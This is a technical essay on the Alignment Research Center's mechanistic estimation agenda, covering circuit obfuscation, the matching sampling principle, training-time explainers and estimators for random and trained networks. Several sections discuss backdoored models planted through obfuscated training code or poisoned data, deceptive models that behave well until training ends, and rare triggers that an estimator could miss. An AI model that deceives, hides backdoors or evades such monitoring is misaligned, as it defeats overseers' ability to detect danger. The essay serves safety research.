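After many thousands of random changes to a large circuit, it might be impossible to see why the resulting circuit *C* has *P*. But whoever made the changes can still supply an explanation π, which consists of the original circuit and the random bits that determined the changes. *V* repeats the scrambling, checks that the result matches *C* gate for gate, and confirms that the original has *P* for some simple reason. An efficient scrambler uses only polynomially many random bits, so π is short enough. *V* again accepts only circuits that have *P*, because any circuit that passes computes the same function as the original.

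The original circuit alone would not be enough, because *V* would then have to confirm that the two circuits compute the same function. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (Jordan, 2013) proves that this is as hard as any problem in coNP.

Circuits scrambled in this way are therefore not counterexamples to the conjecture. They do give some reason to doubt ARC's further belief that π can always be about as short as the circuit, because the record of a long scrambling process may be much longer than the resulting circuit.

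### Why the reason may be impossible to find

Suppose no efficient test, even one that reads all the gates, could distinguish scrambled circuits with *P* from random circuits. Then no efficient algorithm could find explanations for the scrambled circuits, because anyone could turn it into such a test by running it on a circuit and checking the returned π with *V*. No acceptable π exists for at least 99% of random circuits, so *V* would accept at most 1% of them. Even an algorithm that succeeded on only 2% of scrambled circuits would therefore distinguish them from random ones. This argument does not appear in ARC's post, but it follows from the two conditions on *V*.

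The circuit of NOT gates is no use for this purpose. However thoroughly someone scrambles it, a single run shows that it flips every bit. The original circuit must have *P* but otherwise behave like a random permutation. One can build such a circuit in three steps:

1. Scramble the first 2*n* bits with a secret key, in a way that also depends on the last *n* bits.
2. Use another secret key to compute a random-looking string of *n* bits from the first 2*n*, making sure that it is never all zeros. Flip the last *n* bits wherever this string has a 1.
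3. Scramble the first 2*n* bits again, as in the first step but with a new key.

If the input ends in *n* zeros, the second step changes at least one of them to a 1, and the other steps leave the last *n* bits alone, so the circuit has *P*. If one-way functions exist, the keyed steps can be random enough that no efficient algorithm with only black-box access can tell the circuit from a random permutation. An algorithm with only that access would need about 2ⁿ runs to notice that violations of *P* are missing.

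The three steps must still be hidden from someone who can read the gates. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) doesn't guarantee this, because its output need not look like a random circuit. For example, every obfuscated circuit might begin with the same recognisable block of gates. Random circuits almost never begin with this block, so *V* could accept any circuit that does, without any explanation. This would satisfy the conjecture, even though the block doesn't explain why the circuit has *P*.

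### Local mixing

A method called *local mixing* comes closer. It disguises a reversible circuit through many small changes like those in the three-wire example. Each change is easy to undo on its own, but in *Towards General-Purpose Program Obfuscation via Local Mixing*, Canetti, Chamon and colleagues hope that many together are impossible to undo. They compare the process to heating a material until its original arrangement disappears.

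Their plan starts with a scrambler for random circuits of limited length, and they give only informal arguments that it is secure. They build iO for all circuits from any secure scrambler of this kind. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (2026) describes the method as hiding each gate inside a random-looking circuit, joining the pieces, and then scrambling the joins.

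The proof that this works rests on a new assumption about random reversible circuits. It concerns a circuit *C* split into two parts, *C*₁ and *C*₂, with a random circuit *R* and then *R* in reverse, which cancels it, inserted between them. *C*₁ and *R* are together replaced with a random, much longer circuit that computes the same function as the pair, and the reversed *R* and *C*₂ are replaced in the same way. The assumption is that no efficient test can distinguish the result from a random circuit of the same length that computes the same function as *C*. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that if the assumption is false, there may be no efficient way to show it, since nobody knows how to generate the circuits it describes.

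Canetti and colleagues want every moderately long stretch of the scrambled circuit to look random, while the whole circuit still computes its original function. For the argument above to show that explanations are impossible to find, the whole circuit must look random. That seems plausible for the circuit built in three steps, because its function already looks random, but they do not claim it. A test could distinguish the scrambled circuit from a random one by detecting that it has a much shorter equivalent, which a long random circuit almost certainly lacks. Canetti and colleagues see a connection between their assumption and the difficulty of recognising whether a random-looking string has a short description.

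If obfuscation can hide whole circuits this well, some circuits have a property that would arise by chance with probability e^(−2ⁿ), and the property has a short explanation that no efficient algorithm can find from the gates. These circuits would be extreme exceptions to Gowers's suggestion that greater coincidences are easier to explain, at least on average.

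## Building the explanation while the network is trained

Someone who watches a circuit being obfuscated can explain the result by recording the steps, rather than searching for an explanation afterwards. ARC hopes that something similar works for neural networks. An algorithm would run alongside training and record each piece of structure as gradient descent adds it, so nobody would have to work out the explanation from the finished weights.

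### Searching for both at once

Christiano gave an early version of the argument in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* His simplest hope was that an explanation needs no more parameters than the model. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, has 175 billion parameters and tends to use the words "happy" and "smile" together. If some explanation of this tendency also fits in 175 billion parameters, a blind search through all possible explanations takes no longer than a blind search through all possible models.

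Real training moves in small steps. Suppose each step tries random changes to the model and keeps one that improves its score. The argument then has to show that, at each step, a good explanation of the current model can be turned into a good explanation of the next one with a change no larger than the change to the model. Christiano thought that if this worked for such a local search, it would very plausibly work for gradient descent. But each step assumes a good explanation of the current model, so an explainer that fails to find one at any step may never find one again.

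He also saw that an explanation can be larger than the thing it explains. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and all other cells are dead at the next step. These rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down. A *glider* is a group of five live cells that reappears in the same shape one cell further along a diagonal every four steps.

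Suppose a model fills a large grid at random, with one cell in ten alive, runs the rules for 1,000 steps and reports what two sensors detect. Activity at sensor B follows activity at sensor A surprisingly often, because gliders travel from A to B. Another correlation might depend on one particular 250-cell pattern, which takes more bits to describe than the rules do.

Gliders are nevertheless easy to find, because they only matter if they turn up by chance. A glider fits into a three-by-three square of cells. In a random five-by-five patch, the chance that the central square holds a glider and the cells around it are all dead is about one in 51,000, counting all 16 forms a glider can take. A grid of a million cells therefore starts with about twenty such isolated gliders. An explainer could run random patches for four steps each and look for a shape that has moved. Finding a glider this way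 would take roughly five million cell updates, compared with a billion for running the whole grid.

Christiano therefore conjectured that finding an explanation is no harder than finding and running the model. He said only that this looked plausible and that ARC had not found a clear counterexample. The glider example is a favourable case because nobody arranged the grid. If someone had hidden one elaborate machine among the starting cells, random patches would not reveal it, and the explainer would need to know how that person chose the cells.

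### The matching sampling principle

In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center stated its hopes more exactly as the matching sampling principle (MSP). The principle concerns a program with parameters θ that takes two inputs, *c* and *x*, and returns a number. The input *c* specifies a question, and *x* supplies the remaining randomness. The task is to estimate μ(*c*), the average output over *x*. For example, *c* could be a chess position and *x* the random choices two chess programs make while playing on from it, in which case μ(*c*) would be how often the first program wins.

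The MSP says that for every architecture there is an estimator *G*, such that for every θ there is an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

- *G* takes at most a constant factor longer than running the program 1/ε² times
- *G* is as accurate as sampling, on average over random questions
- *G* is mechanistic.

The accuracy condition is

average of (*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − μ(*c*))² ≤ ε² × average of *V*(*c*),

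where *V*(*c*) is the variance of the result as *x* changes, and both averages are over random *c*. The right-hand side is the expected squared error of a sampler that runs the program 1/ε² times. If the chess program wins half its games and ε is 1/100, the sampler plays 10,000 games and is typically off by half a percentage point. The estimator must do as well in about the same time without assuming that unplayed games resemble played ones.

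The estimator is chosen before θ, so the same estimator has to work for every θ. Facts about a particular network therefore can't be built into it and have to come from π.

ARC's first attempt at the statement had no *c*, and it was trivially true apart from the word "mechanistic", because π could contain the answer. If *c* is a 100-bit question, there are 2¹⁰⁰ answers, too many for π to contain. But ARC can't demand accuracy on every question, because the question could itself be a program, which the network then runs. Since π cannot depend on *c*, the estimator would have to understand the most deviously constructed program anyone could submit, without any advice about it. A 2026 reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher's critique, adds that anyone who picks out a very specific question of *n* bits may have to supply another *n* bits of advice. An average over random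 questions can also hide a large error on a rare one.

To explain how an estimator that does not extrapolate could perform as well as one that does, ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits. A simple analysis of its gates suggests an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a difference that sampling can detect after about 10,000 runs. ARC considers two possible reasons for the discrepancy.

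Gates may share inputs, which makes them correlated. In the circuit (*x*₁ and *x*₂) and (*x*₂ and *x*₃), treating the two brackets as independent gives an average of 1/16, but the true average is 1/8 because *x*₂ appears in both. An explanation can include this correlation, and the estimator then corrects its answer without running the circuit.

Alternatively, only the first ten input bits may matter, and the circuit may happen to return 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Here π contains only the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator tries the combinations. If it has time for only 512, it assumes that half of the others return 1, and its expected squared error is about a quarter of the sampler's. That is a modest gain, which is why ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimates can *match* sampling in general. It expects them to do much better on networks with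 a lot of structure.

### Training and explaining

The basic MSP states that a good explanation exists but does not cover how to find one. The "train and explain" version adds two algorithms. A training algorithm *T* turns a random seed *s* into parameters θ. In ordinary training, *s* determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. An explaining algorithm *E* turns the same seed into an explanation π.

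The statement is now that every architecture has an estimator *G* such that, for every *T*, there is an *E* that takes at most a constant factor longer than *T* and lets *G* meet the same three conditions for every ε. The accuracy condition now averages over random seeds as well as random questions. If *T* and *E* both have unlimited time, this reduces to the basic MSP, because *T* can pick the parameters that are hardest to explain and *E* can pick the most helpful explanation.

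If explaining takes as long as training, the total computation doubles, which ARC calls a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. But the statement doesn't specify the constant, so *E* could also take a thousand times as long as *T*.

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) does not refute this version, because *E* receives the seed and can repeat everything *T* did. Suppose *T* works as follows:

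1. It uses the seed to choose a secret key and a whole number *t* between 0 and 100.
2. It writes a program that applies a pseudorandom function to *x*, reads the result as a whole number from 0 to 99, and returns 1 if that number is below *t*.
3. It obfuscates the program and translates the result into the weights of a network.

The network's average output is about *t*/100. A sampler can measure this, but deducing it from the weights requires understanding an obfuscated program. *E* carries out the first two steps, stops before the obfuscation and puts the readable program into π. This takes less time than *T*, and *G* can read *t* from the program.

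Winer makes the same case in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). If an attacker could obfuscate a network's weights, he writes, ordinary mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC plans to watch training and note new structures as they appear in the weights. The explanation would gain each fact as the model learned it, such as that a certain chemical improves refrigerators but destroys ozone, or that a certain position in Go calls for certain moves. If a harmful plan depended on a fact that the model had learned and people hadn't, the estimated probability of catastrophe should still rise.

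Winer goes further and says ARC believes that monitoring training is *necessary* for probes that stand up to an adversary. He thinks cryptography suggests it would be completely infeasible to extract all these facts from the finished model. This claim is well supported for methods that must work on every possible network. It is less certain for the networks that gradient descent produces, because nobody has shown that they resemble obfuscated programs. The argument also doesn't show that monitoring is enough. In the example with *t*, the training algorithm wrote a readable program before scrambling it, but gradient descent never writes one.

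### Who gets to watch

The train-and-explain version is a claim that an explainer exists for each training algorithm, and it includes no method for constructing one. For example, suppose *T* ignores its seed and prints one fixed list of weights, which is an obfuscated program. If the basic MSP is true, a suitable *E* exists, because *E* can also ignore the seed and print a good explanation of those weights. But someone who has only *T* has only the finished weights to work from when looking for that explanation.

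If ARC promised a single efficient method that could read any *T* and construct its *E*, this example would turn it into a method for explaining any network from its weights. Such a method probably doesn't exist under the assumptions that make obfuscation possible. People who download a network from a stranger are in this position, because for them training consists only of copying a file.

Training code can also be obfuscated. The company in the loan example could sell the bank a scrambled training program that draws a secret key, plants a backdoor and outputs ordinary-looking weights. The company could write an explainer for the program. The bank could log every operation as the program ran, but the log would add no information to the code and the seed, since anyone who has both can reproduce it.

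Ordinary gradient descent is safer in this respect because its code is short and public, but its inputs may not be public. In the cosine backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, the secret is how the company generates the supposedly random numbers. The MSP gives *E* the seed from before that step. A developer has this advantage only if they supplied the randomness themselves or can verify where it came from.

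Poisoned data creates the same gap. A fixed dataset counts as part of *T*, so the MSP allows an *E* that already contains the poisoner's secret, but the developer has no such *E*. Kaneko's result is somewhat reassuring, since an attacker can't use mislabelled examples to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

None of this is a serious objection if the developer trains a model from scratch with their own code, randomness and data. ARC cares most about this case, because it worries mainly about misbehaviour that nobody planted. But it does mean that monitoring addresses obfuscation only for people who observed the training from the start.

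### Explanations that nobody can check

The MSP does not require the estimator to check that π is true, whereas the no-coincidence conjecture requires an algorithm to reject false explanations for nearly all random circuits. The Alignment Research Center gives two reasons for accepting the lack of such a check in the MSP.

The train-and-explain version already guarantees accuracy on average over the seeds, so a developer who runs the right *E* gets good estimates even if nothing verifies the explanation.

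Some true explanations also have no short proof. Suppose *T* tries many random settings of the parameters and keeps one whose average output is unusually high purely by chance. *E* can observe the selection, but it can only state in π that the parameters are unlucky, and *G* must accept this without proof.

To estimate how much computation checking would take, suppose θ is 1,000 bits long and each θ gives a completely random yes-or-no function of 30-bit inputs. There are about a billion inputs, so the average output is usually within a few hundred-thousandths of 0.5. If someone with unlimited time picks the θ with the highest average from all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, that average will be about 0.50057, which is about 37 standard deviations above 0.5.

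A sampler's typical error falls to the size of this excess after about 775,000 runs. An estimator that can't rely on π uses an average of one half for every input it hasn't tried, so it has to try most of the billion inputs. That takes about 1,400 times as many runs as sampling, and the ratio grows in proportion to the length of θ. This is why ARC says that a version with verifiable explanations would have to give *G* |θ| times as long to run, where |θ| is the length of the parameters, which would be infeasible for a network with a trillion parameters.

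Without verification, an explanation is only as trustworthy as the process that produced it. The loan company could deliver a backdoored model with an explanation that describes the clean model, and the bank's estimator would accept the explanation and report no problem. An error in the developer's own explainer could also go unnoticed, at least for rare events that sampling cannot check.

### Can gradient descent hide something from itself?

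Explaining a network produced by ordinary training depends largely on an informal assumption that gradient descent can learn to detect whatever it has built into a network. The intuition is that a value appears in a network's activations because gradient descent trained later layers to use it, so a second network trained in the same way should be able to learn to read it too.

This seems reasonable for values that later layers use directly, but an explanation also needs to account for why a value is what it is, and a layer can use the value without containing that account. One-way functions are an extreme case, since a network can compute one even though no efficient algorithm can invert it. Learning to read a value must also be about as easy as learning to produce it, or the explainer will fall behind the network. This could happen even if nobody hides anything. For example, the Fermat primality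 test may be much easier to find than stronger tests.

ARC's own plan makes the assumption harder to meet. As Winer describes it, developers would eventually train the model to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. Training would then favour any change that lowered the estimate, including one that only made the danger harder for the explainer to detect. ARC answers that the explainer would follow each such change as it was made, so the estimate would account for it. The train-and-explain conjecture is that the explainer can do this, but nobody has proved it for gradient descent on any realistic network.

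### Random half-spaces

ARC began testing the MSP on problems where nothing has been learned, so no explanation is needed. One such problem is to find the probability that a random point in *n*-dimensional space lies on the positive side of each of *k* random directions. This is the share of a sphere that lies inside *k* random half-spaces, and also the probability that every neuron in a one-layer random network is active.

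A first guess is 1/2ᵏ, which treats the half-spaces as independent. For two directions at a right angle, this gives the correct probability, 1/4. If the angle is 60 degrees, the half-spaces overlap more and the probability is 1/3. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so each pair needs only a small correction. But there may be many pairs, and larger groups need corrections too.

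ARC's method starts with the constant function 1 and multiplies in one half-space at a time. After each multiplication, it replaces the result with the closest polynomial of low degree, which keeps the expression manageable. Finally, it calculates the polynomial's exact average. The degree is the largest *d* for which *n*ᵈ is at most 1/ε². With 100 dimensions and time for a million samples, the degree is 3.

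Finding the closest polynomial by ordinary regression would take time proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is too slow to compete. ARC reduced this to roughly 1/ε² by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, a standard family whose members are uncorrelated when the inputs follow a bell curve.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to other problems that involve a product of many random factors. At each stage, the method keeps the information most likely to affect the final answer, given what is known about the factors still to come. The problems include counting the solutions of a random logical formula in which every clause has three parts, and estimating permanents, which are sums over all the ways to pick one entry from each row and column of a grid. The methods match or beat sampling up to logarithmic factors, except for permanents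 of random grids of 0s and 1s, where they fall behind by more than that. They all depend on the problem being highly symmetric.

### Random networks

The most complete result so far is for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating such a network's average output on bell-curve inputs without running the network. The method uses *cumulants*, numbers that summarise the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

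A three-neuron network shows the principle. Two independent, normally distributed inputs with mean 0 and variance 1 go into two ReLU neurons, *a* and *b*. A third ReLU neuron receives *a* − *b*.

- The average of *a* is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and its variance is about 0.341. The same goes for *b*.
- So *a* − *b* has an average of 0 and a variance of about 0.682.
- If *a* − *b* followed a bell curve, the third neuron's average output would be about 0.329.
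- In fact *a* − *b* is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, and the true average is about 0.282. Taking the fourth-order cumulant into account brings the estimate down to about 0.313.

The estimate is poor because only two neurons feed into the third. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up hundreds of small contributions, so the total is much closer to a bell curve. Wu and colleagues carried the cumulants up to order *K* through the network, layer by layer, and found that the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ as the width *n* grows.

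Two different neurons usually have a small covariance, of order 1/√*n* in a network of width *n*, but a neuron's variance does not shrink with width. Approximations that are harmless for pairs of different neurons therefore cause errors that remain as the network gets wider when the same neuron appears twice in a term. The algorithm handles these repeated terms separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this adjustment and a related one, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

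For networks of fixed depth and width *n* with polynomial activation functions, the paper's best algorithm provably achieves a squared error of order ε² in time of order *n*/ε². Sampling takes time of order *n*²/ε² to reach the same error, so it is slower by a factor proportional to the width. The proof requires ε² to be at most of order 1/*n*². A simpler version of the algorithm only matches sampling.

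Their experiments used ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. The comparison is of squared error for the same amount of arithmetic.

| Hidden layers | Best algorithms compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse once they track fourth-order cumulants |

The advantage is larger for rare events. In one test, the final layer returned 1 only if its input exceeded 3. The algorithm estimated probabilities near two in a million with a relative error below 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 random runs. That many random runs would nearly always produce no such event.

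These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center says its algorithms often take more wall-clock time than sampling because it has not seriously optimised the code.

Wu and colleagues also trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, using their estimates in place of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may have become less accurate as the student's weights stopped being random.

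In June 2026, ARC announced a contest with AIcrowd to find better algorithms for random networks, initially with eight hidden layers. Contestants may use any method, including sampling. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that scored 4.2 times better than the sampling reference by running every network on the same carefully chosen set of inputs. These inputs form a "5-design", which means that averaging any polynomial of degree five or less over them gives its exact average over a sphere.

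The MSP compares mechanistic estimates only with random sampling, so that entry does not refute it. Wu and colleagues also conjecture that a mechanistic method can match *any* estimation procedure if it has access to how the parameters were selected, and the entry matters more for this bolder claim. Their intuition is that checking blindly should never beat choosing deliberately what to check. A fixed set of inputs is chosen deliberately, though without regard to the particular network's weights.

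### One trained layer

ARC has gone further with networks that have one very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random and fixed, and gradient descent trains only the weights out of it. Of the problems described here, this is the only one in which the estimator needs an explanation.

Tracking low-order cumulants no longer works, because training can produce output weights that cancel the low-order effects and leave the high-order ones. The terms that the algorithm drops may then be the largest. ARC instead approximates the network's output, before any final activation function, by a polynomial in its inputs, and stores the coefficients in tables, one for each degree. With 10 inputs, the tables for degrees 1, 2 and 3 have 10, 100 and 1,000 entries. If the hidden layer has 10,000 neurons, it has 10,000 trained weights, so all three tables fit into an explanation no longer than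 the list of weights.

An explainer could build the tables during training. The output is a weighted sum over the hidden neurons, so each neuron contributes to every table entry a fixed amount multiplied by its trained weight. When gradient descent changes a weight, the entry changes in proportion, so the explainer can keep the tables up to date by adding these changes. ARC believes the tables can be learned in parallel with training, as the MSP requires.

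The estimator must still calculate the average output from the tables, which involves an infinite sum of products of table entries. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. For layers that are large but not enormous, ARC was still looking for an efficient method when it described the work in 2025.

Goldwasser and colleagues planted their backdoor in cosine networks with this same structure, a random hidden layer and trained output weights. But ARC's guarantee would average over truly random hidden weights, so it would not cover weights that an attacker chose using a secret direction, unless the explanation also recorded that choice.

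### Networks with learned structure

None of these methods yet handles a trained network with hidden structure. In the random problems there is nothing to explain, and in the two-layer problem the tables the explainer fills in are chosen in advance. Nobody has demonstrated an explainer that finds an unfamiliar mechanism as gradient descent creates it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its plan to a proof by induction. The base case is a random network, because every network starts out random. The inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, would be an algorithm that updates the explanation after each step of training. One idea is for the explanation to describe a more structured random process whose typical results look like the trained weights. The estimator would then treat the trained network as a random draw from that process, much as it now treats the weights of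 an untrained network as random draws from a bell curve.

Such a description would be a compressed form of the weights, and an estimator could check it by unpacking it and comparing the result with the actual weights. ARC's original version of the idea requires the unpacking to take time proportional to the number of weights. That may be too strict for an obfuscated program. Its short description consists of the original program and the random bits used to scramble it, so unpacking it means running the obfuscator again. ARC doubts that the idea works quite as stated. If a network begins by applying a one-way function to its own weights, the useful structure may be in the function's output, and compressing the weights would miss it.

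Winer suggests using a series of descriptions instead. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games only by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed therefore describes the finished network completely, but running it means repeating all the training. The explanation might include that program, a longer one that runs faster, a still longer and faster one, and so on. Winer says ARC does not fully understand how such descriptions relate to watching the training itself.

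For now, ARC is testing its ideas on very small networks. Its *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. *AlgZoo* treats an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of its loss, the score that training is designed to lower. Researchers can then test an explanation by checking whether the estimate is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, says that meeting this standard can be surprisingly difficult even for models with dozens to hundreds of parameters.

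These networks are small enough for a researcher to print out every weight, and nobody has tried to obfuscate them, so cryptography can't be the cause of the difficulty. ARC may just lack the right techniques, since its work on the MSP is recent. But Winer acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use learned structure, and he writes that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

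## How much must be explained, and whether a rare trigger would show

ARC wants its explanations to cover everything a network computes. This goal is at least clear for a small network that finds the second-largest number in a list, because the task, the inputs and the network are all mathematical objects. A language model also contains a great deal that it learned from its training text, and it is less clear what explaining that would mean. It is also not obvious that "everything" includes a trigger so rare that it hardly affects any average.

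### Facts with no explanation inside the network

ARC has pointed its readers to a series of critical essays by David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who expected anomaly detection to raise frequent false alarms. His greatest worry is about cases like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continuing "Barack" with "Obama". It does this because a man of that name became president, and a full account of how that happened would run through American politics and eventually back to the Big Bang. The weights contain none of this, so for someone studying the network, it is a brute fact that "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in the training text.

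If some facts can go unexplained, it is hard to say which ones. A developer could observe that the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, and describe this as just another pattern learned from the training data. The same description would be equally true of a deceptive model that was waiting for training to end.

In 2025 ARC planned to limit the explainer's computation to a percentage of that used for training, rather than draw a sharp line around what must be explained. A score would reward the explainer for explaining the most important things first. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could write such a score. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but contains no theory connecting the two. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better, so the score might push the explainer to rediscover Newton's physics.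 It could use its whole budget on such discoveries and never reach the part of the network that determines when the model deceives.

One proposed remedy was to start from the catastrophe detector and work backwards. ARC imagined building the detector from a weaker, trusted model that can recognise any catastrophic action given plenty of time. The explainer would treat the detector and the untrusted model as a single program and explain only why this program almost never returns 1. But nobody had a method for tracing this back to the relevant parts of the untrusted model.

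Explanations that mention goals cause a different problem. People explain why a shop has food on its shelves by saying that the staff are competent and that stocking shelves is their job. An explanation of why a camera shows a diamond could say that a competent AI system aims to keep a diamond on camera. That explanation would be true whether the system guards the diamond or tampers with the camera. Matolcsi never found out how much of an explanation ARC would allow to rely on goals in this way.

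An ARC researcher who answered him in 2025 first hoped to set aside the question of brute facts, but later agreed that no realistic application could avoid it, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real-world data. Having a second network generate the inputs from random numbers doesn't avoid the problem either. It makes the probability of a catastrophe a purely mathematical quantity, but the generator has to be trained on real data, so it contains the same brute facts.

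### Separating the computation from the data

In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC took a bolder position in a reply to Matolcsi. The researcher said that ARC now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system, and that only data from an unknown source can contain brute facts.

The reply uses chess to show what has changed. ARC previously thought it might have to accept "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a fact without explanation. This was alarming because "the model tells the truth" might then have been acceptable without explanation too. But the value of a queen follows from the rules of chess. An estimator should be able to predict how much less often a model will win against a given opponent after losing its queen.

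ARC has also dropped the idea of rationing explanations by importance. The explainer now builds one explanation π of the whole network instead of choosing which behaviours to explain. This explanation is about as long as the list of weights, which should be enough to answer typical questions. The estimator works through as much of the endless unstructured detail that remains as its computing time allows. In the earlier example of a circuit that depends on only ten of its input bits, this detail is the list of 1,024 outputs, which the estimator computes itself.

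The Alignment Research Center gives a loose argument that π need not be much longer than the list of weights, because an object with far more independent structure than its own size would itself be an outrageous coincidence.

ARC would put facts about the data into a separate learned model, which should make good predictions and be as simple as possible. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact that takes up very few parameters, whereas "this model always behaves nicely" is very complicated because stating it requires a description of the model. Someone could invent a data source that draws prompts at random and discards every prompt on which this particular model would misbehave, which would make good behaviour a fact about the data. But no ordinary learning method would produce such an elaborate theory instead of a simpler one.

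This settles the question for chess programs and for the small networks that ARC now studies. If ARC cannot explain one of these, it can no longer call the behaviour a brute fact. The Newton problem also looks less serious, because the model of the data can include falling apples and the orbiting Moon as two separate facts, and neither has to be derived.

The reply acknowledges that, for the data, somebody must still decide which facts about the world to model. ARC wants roughly the facts that the network itself has learned. Gradient descent found those by reducing prediction error, so a second learner that reduces the same error should find them too. ARC has not tested this, and plans to do so once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. The researcher thinks the new position makes the early steps of the plan look much more ambitious and the later ones more plausible. The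 reply also concedes that if an AI system builds another one to do its job, ARC's methods cannot guarantee that the new system will be aligned.

A sceptic in the 2025 discussion pointed out that ordinary training picks up useful knowledge because it improves the score, but an explainer must also account for scheming, which may not improve the score at all. The same problem applies to backdoors. ARC now answers that π should cover all learned structure, useful or not, but its formal requirements do not ensure this for rare triggers.

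### One trigger among 2¹⁰⁰ inputs

Take a network that reads 100 bits and misbehaves on exactly one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. A detector returns 1 on that input and 0 on all others, so the average to be estimated is *p* = 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The matching sampling principle (MSP) allows a mechanistic estimate the same squared error as a sampler with the same computing time, which is the variance *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the number of runs. With time for a million runs, the limit is about

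10⁻⁶ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻³⁷.

An estimator that simply answers 0 is off by 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and its squared error is

2⁻²⁰⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶¹.

This is smaller than the limit by a factor of more than 10²⁴, so the estimator passes easily even though it has missed the rare trigger.

If the sampler makes 1/ε² runs, the answer 0 passes whenever *p*² ≤ ε²*p*(1 − *p*), which for small *p* means *p* is below about ε². The table shows some cases for a million runs.

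| Probability of a catastrophe | Squared error of answering 0 | Squared error allowed | Does 0 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | No |
| 1 in a billion | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁵ | Yes |
| 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ | 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 8 × 10⁻³⁷ | Yes |

The middle row matters in practice, because a model that handles a billion requests a day would produce about one such catastrophe daily.

*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an introduction by an outside writer, calls someone who always answers 0 a "lazy estimator" and gives the example of a four-digit lock. If one combination in 10,000 opens the lock, an estimate of 0 for the chance that a random combination works has a squared error of only 10⁻⁸. A sampler needs about 10,000 random tries to match that, which is enough to test every combination in order.

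The MSP must hold for every ε, but in the 100-bit example the estimator can meet the accuracy requirement at every budget even if π never mentions the trigger. An answer of 0 remains acceptable until the budget reaches 2¹⁰⁰ runs, and by then the estimator can try every input.

Asking about smaller parts of the input does not help either. Suppose the question *c* fixes the first 50 bits and the estimator must average over the other 50. The answer 0 then passes until the budget reaches 2⁵⁰ runs, which is again enough to try every setting of those bits.

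ARC expects to do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, so it does not rely on just matching sampling's performance to catch rare catastrophes. For example, a password backdoor might make a network misbehave only when all 100 input bits match a stored string. If π includes this fact, the estimator can multiply one half by itself 100 times to get the exact probability of misbehaviour, 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Winer's overview for the Alignment Research Center describes the goal as estimating how often rare failures will happen without having seen one. *Returning to ARC* describes answering questions that are intractable for sampling as one of ARC's most ambitious goals.

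The work on random networks by Wilson Wu and colleagues gives some support to this hope. In the test where their algorithm estimated probabilities near two in a million to within 30%, the MSP would have allowed a typical error about nine times as large as the probability, so an estimate of 0 would also have passed. But those networks were untrained, and the MSP doesn't imply that estimates will be similarly accurate for a trained network with a backdoor. An explainer could satisfy the principle and leave out the backdoor. To rule this out, ARC needs either a stricter standard of accuracy or an explainer that records all the structure it finds, whether or not the standard requires it.

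### Estimating rare outputs of small language models

ARC has tried to estimate the probabilities of rare events in trained language models, although without the kind of explanation it ultimately wants. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used three small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with one, two and four layers. Instead of a catastrophe, they used a harmless event, in which the model picks one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next.

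The researchers wrote eight recipes for random inputs, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, English words, and fragments of Python code ending in a colon. Each recipe draws every token independently. For each model and recipe, they ran the model on 2³² inputs, or about 4.3 billion, to measure how often it picked each token. They then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The estimation methods were limited to 2¹⁶ runs, or 65,536, so plain sampling would usually miss a selected token entirely.

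Squared error would have been a poor way to compare the methods, for the same reason that 0 passes the test in the MSP. Wu and Hilton instead used a score that depends only on the ratio of the true probability *p* to the estimate *q*:

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1.

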